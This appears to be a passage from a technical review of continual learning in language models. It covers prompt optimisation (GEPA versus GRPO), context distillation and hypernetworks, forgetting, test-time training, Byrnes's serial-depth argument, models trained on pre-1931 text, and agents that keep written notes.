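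### Language models that revise their own instructions

Language-model agents can also learn from their attempts through context or through weight updates. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared the two. Their method, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and improves the prompt. It works as follows:

1. The agent tries a few training tasks with the current prompt. Each scored attempt is called a rollout.
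2. A language model reads the prompt, the agent's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It then writes a new prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA also scores it on a larger validation set.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one validation task, with better odds for prompts that lead on more tasks.

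The selection in the last two steps happens outside the model, so GEPA is not a pure case of an inner learner.

The comparison was with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards in the group. It then makes answers with a positive weight more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the weights are +2.65 for the successful answer and −0.38 for each of the others.

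The table gives the scores of Qwen3 8B in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
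| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks, with about a sixth of the rollouts on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results. The rollout counts exclude calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

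GRPO clearly did better on AIME, which suggests that instructions help less when the model needs more skill at the task itself, though one benchmark is weak evidence. On IFBench, GRPO made the model slightly worse, so it may not have been a strong enough baseline. However, full fine-tuning gave similar results to the LoRA version in the table.

Unlike weight updates, GEPA's prompts can also move between models. The prompts it wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, from 53% to 62%.

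### What a written reflection adds

A reward that only marks success or failure carries at most one bit of information per rollout, and an average of 0.47 bits if the agent succeeds 10% of the time. An error message that identifies the faulty line in a 1,000-line program can supply about 10 bits. When GRPO samples groups of eight answers at a 10% success rate, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups because every answer gets zero weight in the update.

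Written feedback also helps assign credit. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, even tokens that had nothing to do with the result. A model that reads the whole attempt can find the step that went wrong and write a rule about it. For HotpotQA, GEPA began with a one-line instruction to produce a search query. Its revised prompt instructed GPT-4.1 Mini to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of one parish but the question was about the whole region, the next query should name the region. The model can turn a few failures into such a rule because it learned about parishes and regions in pretraining.

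GEPA stored its lessons in the prompt, while GRPO stored them in the weights, but GEPA also received written feedback that GRPO did not receive. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of feedback for weight updates. In its method, SDPO, the model reads feedback on its own attempt and predicts the attempt's tokens again with the feedback in context. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards those it made with the feedback.

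On scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming, SDPO needed fewer samples and reached higher accuracy than strong methods that use only a scalar reward. It did better even when the environment returned only a score, by using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. Some of GEPA's lead over GRPO may therefore come from richer feedback rather than from not updating the weights. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give GEPA and a weight-updating method like SDPO the same rollouts and feedback.

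### Later tests of GEPA

Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt written by hand raised it by only 2 points, which could have been chance. But much of what the model learned from GEPA was how to present its answers. The new prompt included instructions to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. The gain on the benchmark is real, but it comes from a single run of GEPA and is weak evidence of learning mathematics.

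*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to a command-line agent, first on one set of tasks and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Most of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, and some of it appeared to contain details copied from the first set. The prompt made the agent worse on tasks it had not seen, so prompts can evidently overfit just as weights can. A version of GEPA that could also edit the agent's code failed to produce a working candidate in the first phase.

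Other researchers combine the two kinds of learning. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates rounds of GEPA with GRPO. Each of its GRPO steps takes 256 rollouts, so the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best IFBench prompt would cover fewer than three steps. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents that kept a record of past experience had to look things up less often. Adding GRPO preserved this benefit and also made the agents inspect and verify their work more. Adding SDPO, which provides a richer training signal than GRPO, did not reliably do both.

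Better prompts do not always lead to better weights. *P²O* (2026) used GEPA to find prompts that helped a model with hard maths problems, then trained the model's weights on the results. The model averaged 24.4% on hard development problems with prompts written by Kimi-K2, a much stronger model, and 16.2% with prompts it wrote itself. Yet it ended up worse after training with Kimi-K2's prompts than after training with its own. The researchers hypothesise that a prompt helps training only if it draws out behaviour that the model can absorb into its weights.

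## Moving what was learned in context into the weights

Models often fail to use a fact they were fine-tuned on, even when they can easily use the same fact in context. Weights may be a poor place to store new facts, or the problem may be the usual training method, which teaches the model to predict the source text. If a different method closes the gap with the same new data, the usual method is the more likely cause. Lampinen and colleagues nearly closed the gap by supplementing the training text with inferences that a model drew in context. Later methods build on the same idea, and one performs nearly as well as a model with the right document in its prompt.

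### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without a document to reproduce the predictions it makes with the document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions about the document.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model with frozen weights, reads the document and a question and writes an answer. The system records the probabilities it gave to the possible tokens at each position.
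3. The student, a copy with trainable weights, gets the question and the teacher's answer but no document. It assigns its own probabilities at each position.
4. Gradient descent changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L(θ_c) = E[ Σₜ KL( p(yₜ | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ) ‖ p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ_c) ) ]

where c is the document, x is a question, y is the teacher's answer, θ stands for the original weights and θ_c for the student's. E is the average over questions and answers. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

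Suppose the question is whether Zorvathine is solid at −20 °C. With the document, the teacher gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%. Without it, the student gives them 30% and 70%. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79. Its gradient with respect to each answer's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.6 for "No" and +0.6 for "Yes". The gradient is zero once the student gives "No" 90%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "No" would keep pushing that probability towards 100%.

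The questions can also cover things the document doesn't state explicitly. If a question gives the title *Abyssal Melodies* and asks for the composer, the teacher's answer is Hawthorne, and the update strengthens the link from title to composer, which ordinary training on the sentence does not. The procedure adds no outside facts about the document, but it uses extra computation and the model's existing ability to generate good questions.

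The student can also write the answers. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls the version above off-policy. In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer without the document, and the teacher, which has the document, provides the target probabilities for each token of that answer, so training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses this version but swaps the two distributions in the loss.

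### A model that writes its own questions

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested a simpler method that trains on the text of the teacher's answers, not its probabilities. They made up 75 news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, record-breaking and world events, and wrote five multiple-choice questions for each item. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Most questions require working out what follows from the news rather than reciting it.

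The researchers tested six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, both with the news in context and after LoRA training on it. The two smallest, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion, did poorly even with the news in context. In all five subjects, the models with 3 billion or more did well in context and poorly after fine-tuning. The gap therefore appears once a model is good enough to reason from the news in its context.

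Park and colleagues then had each model write new training text with the news item in its context. The text took one of three forms: paraphrases of the item, statements of what it implies, or questions and answers. For the third form, which they call Self-QA, the model first wrote questions about the item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in context. The training examples contained only the questions and answers.

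Self-QA worked best. In the larger models, it came close to in-context accuracy on mathematics and coding, but a clear gap remained in the other three subjects. Training on uses of the news apparently mattered more than training on paraphrases of it, since both methods used 1,024 generated conversations per item, but the paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-parameter model. Variety could still explain part of Self-QA's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, which used only 25 combinations of wording around the same item. Each subject has only 75 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

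The layout of the training examples mattered just as much. When the researchers placed the news before each question and answer in the same training conversation, models of every size learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing. As in Russin and colleagues' grid task, a model that can already answer from its context learns little in its weights. Context distillation avoids the problem because only the teacher is given the document.

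Shadowing may also affect ordinary training on long texts, such as textbooks that define a term before using it.

Training on the news also interfered with in-context learning. In most runs, models got worse at answering with the news in their prompt as they got better at answering without it, though longer training often reversed the decline. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports a similar effect for on-policy distillation. In 8 of 14 setups, a student that did well without the context became less accurate when the researchers gave it back. A model that had fully absorbed the context should give the same answers with or without it, so what these students learned interfered with their use of the context.

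### Self-distillation on real events

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, came closest to matching a model given the document. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that occurred in 2025, after Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended. From these they made question-and-answer pairs totaling roughly five times as much text.

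Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, is on-policy. The student answers a question without help, and a teacher with a model answer or a passage in its context provides the target probabilities. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly. The table gives accuracy in percent. Strict grading requires every detail to be right, while lenient grading accepts an incomplete answer if it contains no errors. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without mentioning them.

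| Method | Direct questions (strict) | Direct questions (lenient) | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right article in context | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |

All the trained models learned from the same articles and stored the results in the same kind of weights, yet their strict accuracy ranged from 9% to 89%. This is strong evidence that the way facts are written into the weights causes most of the weakness of weight updates, at least for a few hundred thousand tokens of facts. The in-context model was also a hard baseline to match, because the researchers always gave it the right article. However, the three procedures trained on different amounts of text, which may partly explain the large gap between raw articles and question-and-answer pairs.

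Self-distillation needs no meta-training, but it took about 2.5 times as many operations as fine-tuning on the same examples, and about four times as long. It also needs a model that already learns well in context. On a set of chemistry questions, it scored below ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. So gradient descent can match in-context learning here by training a model to copy an in-context learner.

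On-policy training, in which the student learns from corrections to its own answers, also contributed. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained a student on answers written by the same kind of teacher. This student did better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the on-policy student. Students also picked up irrelevant habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer mostly fixed this.

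### Networks that turn a document into a weight update

Context distillation needs a separate training run for each document. Doc-to-LoRA replaces that run with one pass through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes the activations that the document produces in a frozen language model and outputs a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that LoRA normally learns by gradient descent. Doc-to-LoRA trains the hypernetwork to minimise the context distillation loss averaged over many documents, with the student's weights set to θ + H(c), where H is the hypernetwork.

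This is meta-training with a different kind of inner learner. The outer loop trains the hypernetwork on many documents, and the inner loop stores what it learns from a new document in weights instead of activations. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million passages, most of them from a 900-million-token web corpus with ten generated questions per passage. Their hypernetwork had 309 million parameters, and the language model was Gemma-2 2B.

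They compared it with ordinary context distillation on 100 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score with the passage in context.

| Method | Share of in-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8 | 9 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6 | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0 | 631 seconds |
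| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6 | 129 seconds |

The top row shows that a small adapter can hold the answer to one question, but it does not show that the adapter can hold the whole passage. Distillation kept improving with more questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of them. The hypernetwork's advantage is that it needs almost no time or data for each new passage, because it learned from millions of others beforehand.

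On longer documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached about 86% of the in-context score on one set of questions that combine several facts, but only 54% on questions about research papers and 48% on a mixed set. The adapters also interfered with what the model already knew. An adapter generated from a single sentence telling the model to be a useful assistant lowered its score on SQuAD questions without the passage from 0.20 to 0.10, probably because every question in the hypernetwork's training had been about the document it was given.

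*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its hypernetwork, CLIK, with a version of Doc-to-LoRA retrained on the same data, using Qwen3-4B for both. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer appears in the reference answer) and recall (how much of the reference answer appears in the model's). The prompt asked for only the answer. The last column averages six sets of questions.

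| Method | SQuAD | ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in context | 71.1 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 50.4 |
| CLIK | 46.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 29.6 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| No document | 15.1 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 |

Neither hypernetwork matches the model with the document, and on average Doc-to-LoRA does worse than the model with no document. But the scores exaggerate how much content the adapters lose. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's recall was 79%, against 90% with the passage in context, but its precision was only 20%, against 67%, because its answers usually contained the right words among many others. The low scores are therefore partly due to the adapted models ignoring the instruction to answer briefly, which was not in their training data. Long answers can also raise recall by chance, so the true loss of content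 is somewhere between the drops in the two measures.

Meta-training took about 13,000 GPU-hours for Doc-to-LoRA and 39,000 for CLIK in this study. If distillation on 100 questions takes 631 seconds per passage, Doc-to-LoRA makes up for its meta-training time after roughly 74,000 passages. This estimate ignores differences between the models and processors in the two studies, and the two methods also differ in accuracy.

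Hypernetworks now work on much larger models. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) presents one for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's most probable next token was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the unmodified model without the document. Both models received the correct preceding tokens at each step. The adapter therefore carries a lot of information about the text, but predicting tokens this way is much easier than answering questions, and the comparison does not include the unmodified model with the document in context.

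Devine and colleagues mention one system, LatentSkill, whose adapters outperformed putting the original text in the prompt. It converts files of instructions for software agents into adapters. Instructions may be easier to absorb than facts, since an adapter can improve how the model does the task without storing every detail of the wording.

The adapter's size also limits how much it can store. Doc-to-LoRA adds parameters to the adapter for each stretch of a long document. *Latent Merger* (2026) instead combines the adapters for several documents into one of fixed size, and finds that the capacity of this combined adapter can become a bottleneck as the number of documents grows. The weights limit what the model can store here only because the adapter is a small part of them.

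### Test-time training

Test-time training keeps gradient descent and prepares the model for it in advance. As the model reads a long text, it takes gradient steps on what it has just read and uses the updated weights to predict what comes next. GPT-2 did this with the Shakespeare passages in Chlon and Huang's experiment, but its pretraining had not prepared its weights for these updates.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) adds this preparation by meta-training the starting weights, as MAML does. In outline, the outer loop looks for starting weights θ₀ that minimise

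Σₜ ℓ(xₜ; θₜ₋₁), where θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α∇ℓ(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next stretch of text, ℓ is the next-token loss and α is the learning rate. The sum is again a prequential code length, but for a learner that updates its weights. Pretraining normally rewards fast learning from context in this way, and meta-training also rewards fast learning by gradient descent.

At test time, the method needs only the text itself, with no teacher or generated questions, but it requires a special form of pretraining and a backward pass through the network for the text it reads. The natural comparison is with full attention over the whole text, and according to the paper, designs that use less compute still make less use of long contexts. Even if test-time training predicted the following text as well as full attention does, the new weights might not support reversals and other inferences, because the updates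 still train the model on the text as written.

### Forgetting

Updating a model's weights can damage its existing abilities, while a context has no effect on the model once it is removed. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal measured this damage while teaching four models from 5,000 made-up news passages (*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, 2026).

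They also tested DiSC, a form of context distillation that needs no generated questions. For several sentences in each passage, the teacher predicts the sentence after reading everything before it, and the student predicts the same sentence without the earlier text. The loss is the divergence between their predictions, so the student learns what it would have learned from reading that text. Computing the loss takes one forward pass for each copy of the model.

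The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

| Model | Questions on the news | Following instructions | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate best for the news | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

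Fine-tuning halved the model's maths score. A different learning rate avoided most of that damage but lowered the news score by about 5 points. DiSC learned more of the news than fine-tuning did at either rate. Both methods trained on the same passages for one epoch, so this comparison is a better data-matched test of the procedure for writing to the weights than the one on natural disasters. DiSC's advantage was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 44.9% and fine-tuning scored 35.1% with its best learning rate for the news. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, fine-tuning with the best rate for the news learned slightly more than DiSC. The researchers also used the maths, coding and instruction benchmarks to choose the learning rates, so both methods' scores on those benchmarks are somewhat optimistic.

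The models mainly lost skills they had gained in post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The more a model had gained on a benchmark from post-training, the more it lost on that benchmark in fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Fine-tuning on news seems to push a model back towards its state before post-training. A teacher made from the same model counters this, because the student is trained to change only where the document changes the model's own predictions.

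On-policy training also helps reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated when training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* found more forgetting when a model trained on its own teacher's successful answers than when it learned from corrections to its own attempts.

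Rehearsing old material is a simpler remedy. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned six sets of facts in sequence. Without rehearsal, it retained 19.3% of its recall of the first set after learning the last. When half of each later round of training repeated earlier sentences, it retained 84.8%. Rehearsal left less room for new facts, and recall of the second set just after training on it fell from 45.8% to 38.1%. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old data.

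In her ICML 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan proposes that a model able to infer its task from context could make more targeted weight updates and so forget less of what it learned before. For example, a model that recognises a French text as French would not need to change the weights it uses for English. The talk's abstract mentions new results on this hypothesis but gives no figures.

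*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compares eight methods for learning to recognise handwritten digits, a few digits at a time. All the methods that send no signal about the current task to the parameters used for prediction forgot substantially, while those that send a strong signal, such as hypernetworks, forgot nothing. But these are small image tasks, and a network built to receive such a signal differs from a language model that has to infer the task from its context.

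Contextual shadowing suggests that smaller updates, which overwrite less of what the model already knows, could also teach it less of the new material. To reduce forgetting without this loss, the context would have to identify the task without revealing the answer.

*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang et al., 2025) instead proposes avoiding forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and learning every task in context. But *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that later tasks in a context can pull predictions away from an earlier one, even though all the earlier examples are still present. More examples of each task reduce the noise but don't remove this interference, which is stronger when the tasks are similar.

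## How far learning can go while the weights stay fixed

A model that learns quickly from a few examples may still be unable to keep learning for long. In the comparisons so far, the new material was a set of facts, a pattern or a game. A mathematician's training, by contrast, takes years, and most of its ideas depend on earlier ones. Whether a network with fixed weights could build up knowledge this way is a separate question from how many examples it needs.

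In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that learning with fixed weights cannot replace continual learning. His examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, a program that improved by playing millions of games against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a career. Both acquire new ways of thinking about their subject and then build on them. Byrnes says that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old stand in for the expert they could become by 35.

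### Imitating another learner

Byrnes's first argument is about imitation. Suppose a network learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting from random play and improving over a million weight updates. A transformer is trained to predict its moves, and then its own weights are frozen. If the original network went on training, it would keep improving, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, even with a context window long enough for every move. To keep improving, the transformer would have to simulate the other network and the combined effect of its updates using only its own activations. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find and run the other network's learning algorithm, but a transformer is limited to the computation that fits in its forward passes.

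In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each attention layer takes one step of gradient descent, so a network with 80 layers could take about 80 steps in one pass. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. The number of layers doesn't strictly limit what the network can learn, because a better procedure, such as Newton's method in regression, may need fewer steps, but nobody knows of a similar shortcut for learning Breakout.

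Algorithm Distillation seems to contradict Byrnes, since its transformers learned new tasks with fixed weights after training on another learner's histories. He suspects that they had mostly learned what good play looks like. To test this, he proposes cutting off the training histories well before the original learner stopped improving, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond that point. In an informal experiment on a bandit game, an LSTM trained to imitate a standard method for 50 pulls kept learning up to the 100th. This is much easier than Breakout, because a bandit player only has to keep a few counts.

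### Understanding stacked concepts in one pass

Byrnes's second argument applies to language models however they were trained. He imagines a model whose training data contain no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts the model would fail.

His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. An eigenvector is a vector that stays on the same line when a matrix stretches or shrinks it. Understanding this requires knowing what a matrix is and how to multiply a vector by one. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the current token and for earlier ones. A layer can process many tokens at once, but it can't form a representation of eigenvectors until lower layers have formed one of matrices.

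Suppose each concept in a series builds on the one before, and a network needs ten layers to process each one. With 80 layers, it could process eight of them in one forward pass. A longer context window would fit more textbooks but would not add layers.

Weight updates don't add layers either, so a model trained on linear algebra still has the same 80 layers in which to answer a question. But gradient descent uses the error at the output to adjust every layer, so even the first few can learn to recognize "eigenvector" as they already recognize "triangle". If the word is new and appears only in the context, the fifth layer has to work with a representation that only four layers have processed. This is the main reason to expect weights to be better than context at storing a long series of ideas that build on one another.

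### Replies to the serial-depth argument

A model can do more computation in sequence by writing down its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so results from the last layer get back to the first. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence.

Suppose the model has to decide whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It can copy out the definition of an eigenvector, then write that the first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times (1, 1), so the answer is yes. Each line needs only one definition or a little arithmetic, so no single forward pass has to work through all the steps.

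Byrnes accepts that a language model can in principle compute anything this way, but he doubts that it would get far on a hard problem. He sees the written reasoning as just a few more pages of textbook. Because the weights haven't changed, each forward pass has to make sense of those pages "with fresh eyes" and with the same number of layers. The model could answer the eigenvector question by following a rule, but a difficult question requires it to choose a useful next step, and Byrnes thinks that to do this it must understand the subject within a single pass.

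He thinks a person's notes work differently because the person changes while writing them. If a student could send her linear algebra notes back to herself before she had learned the subject, she would still need weeks to understand them.

Another reply is that the key-value cache can do the job of updated weights, but the cache limits which results each layer can use. After the model writes a good explanation of a matrix, the keys and values stored for the explanation's last token could hold a compact representation of the idea, which later tokens could look up. However, the fifth layer can look up only what has been through four layers of processing. Earlier layers can use deeper results only if the model turns them into text, and each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000, conveys at most 17 bits.

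The reply therefore depends on whether some text could explain the idea well enough for a model to grasp it in a few layers. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write such text by rewarding notes that help it later. The model could write several explanations, replace any that don't help, or invent analogies that suit it. The researcher who proposed this concedes that current models are bad at it and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes answers that no text could explain eigenvectors in one forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

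Much of this disagreement is empirical. Transformers do have a fixed number of layers, and only tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first. But experiments could measure how many layers it takes to understand a new concept and how much a good explanation reduces that number, and could test whether training can teach models to write such explanations. The toy figure of ten layers per concept could be far too high or too low.

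It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning would pass the linear algebra test. Byrnes's examples of successful learning come from reinforcement learning and human brains, and he doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. In the experiments on invented facts, next-token training on the source text often left a model unable to use those facts. A fair test would use two copies of the model and the same textbooks, putting the textbooks in one copy's context with time to reason and training the other copy on them.

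### Models with a subject missing from their training

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but some researchers have trained models on old text, which leaves out everything invented since. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested a series of such models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. Each model had 100 tries at every problem.

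The models solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale, though models with the same design trained on the modern web, which includes code, did far better.

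Robin Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, concludes that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, but the model can't really do it. That fits Byrnes's prediction, but the test was harder than his thought experiment. The model had some sample functions but no textbook, and it had to write the program without reasoning first. It was also small by current standards, and its training text was full of scanning errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned old books was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

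Models trained on old text are also harder to assess because of the age of their language. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests this with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing questions that required modern knowledge hardly changed any model's score. Rewriting the remaining questions in a setting from before 1800 lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66% to 54%, and raised the scores of two models trained on old text by about 4 points each. An old-text model may therefore do badly on a modern test partly because of the test's wording.

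Keeping later material out of the training data is difficult too. The 13-billion-parameter model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so some later text had got through the filter. That text could inflate the model's Python results, but it can't explain why they were so poor.

### Learning one thing after another in context

Learning a human language from a grammar book and examples is an easier test in one respect, because most of the new words stand for things the model already knows. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost much of their ability in Manchu after they were given Kalamang.

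The experiment also tested a version of Llama 3 in which some groups of weights keep updating as the model reads, each at a different rate. Adding these groups reduced the forgetting, and with three of them the model did nearly as well as when it had learned only one language. This supports the view that weight updates can retain information that is lost in context. However, the modified model was trained on another 15 billion tokens to adapt it to the new design, and the result doesn't show whether a stronger model with fixed weights would forget as much.

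The spacing of examples can also affect how well a model retains what it learns in context. Kang and colleagues gave language models several tasks in one context, each based on a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends on the current one. For some models, spreading out a task's examples improved retention, which was best at a particular spacing, as it is when people study. Mamba and RWKV, two designs that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, forgot in a more human-like way than transformers but retained less overall. These tasks test whether a model can retain several simple patterns, but they don't require it to use one pattern to learn the next.

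*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, one researcher's 2026 overview, describes that kind of cumulative learning as the weakest point of current language models. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest.

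### Written memory

Many practical systems avoid the limits of a single context by having the model keep notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a patient who can't form new memories and relies on a diary. Chatbots save short summaries of past conversations, and programming agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. When a long task fills the context window, the system replaces the history with a summary so the agent can continue.

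*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that this could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context, plus detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. The essay gives a rough budget for a model with a window of a million tokens. If a task needs 500,000 tokens of working space, the other half is free for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories per task, the space lasts

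500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a new model, which could take over the notes, compress them and continue. The model would get the facts for a particular job from its notes, and its general ability would improve with the next round of training.

The essay admits that current models aren't very good at this. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, which means telling apart what it learned in training from what it picked up on the job. It also has to ignore notes that aren't relevant. The author suggests training both skills with reinforcement learning:

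1. The model finishes a task and writes its notes.
2. A fresh copy of the model gets the notes and another task, which is usually similar to the first but sometimes unrelated.
3. The reward depends on how well the copies do over a series of tasks, minus a penalty for long notes.

The unrelated tasks teach the model when to leave its notes alone. The author hadn't tested the method.

A budget of this kind only shows that the notes would fit. It doesn't address Byrnes's objection that a model may be unable to understand notes on ideas that are new to it. He compares such a model to a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and told to design a laser scanner. The man could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. Most jobs are less demanding. A model that keeps notes on a company's customers or software already understands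 what customers and software are, so the essay could be right about most work even if Byrnes is right about new sciences.

In the 2026 agent experiments described earlier, written lessons sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The experiments used fairly short series of tasks, so they don't show what would happen over months or years. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, complains in a talk that people discuss how smart agents are and neglect how much they learn. He is working on benchmarks for agent learning.

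*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that it may be enough for a model to write notes and inferences, retrieve them when relevant, and later train them into its weights. It also considers that something more basic may be missing. Brains have several learning systems that overlap in time, with connections between neurons changing over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has a sharp boundary between what it learns in context and what it learns in training.

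### The mathematical results of 2026

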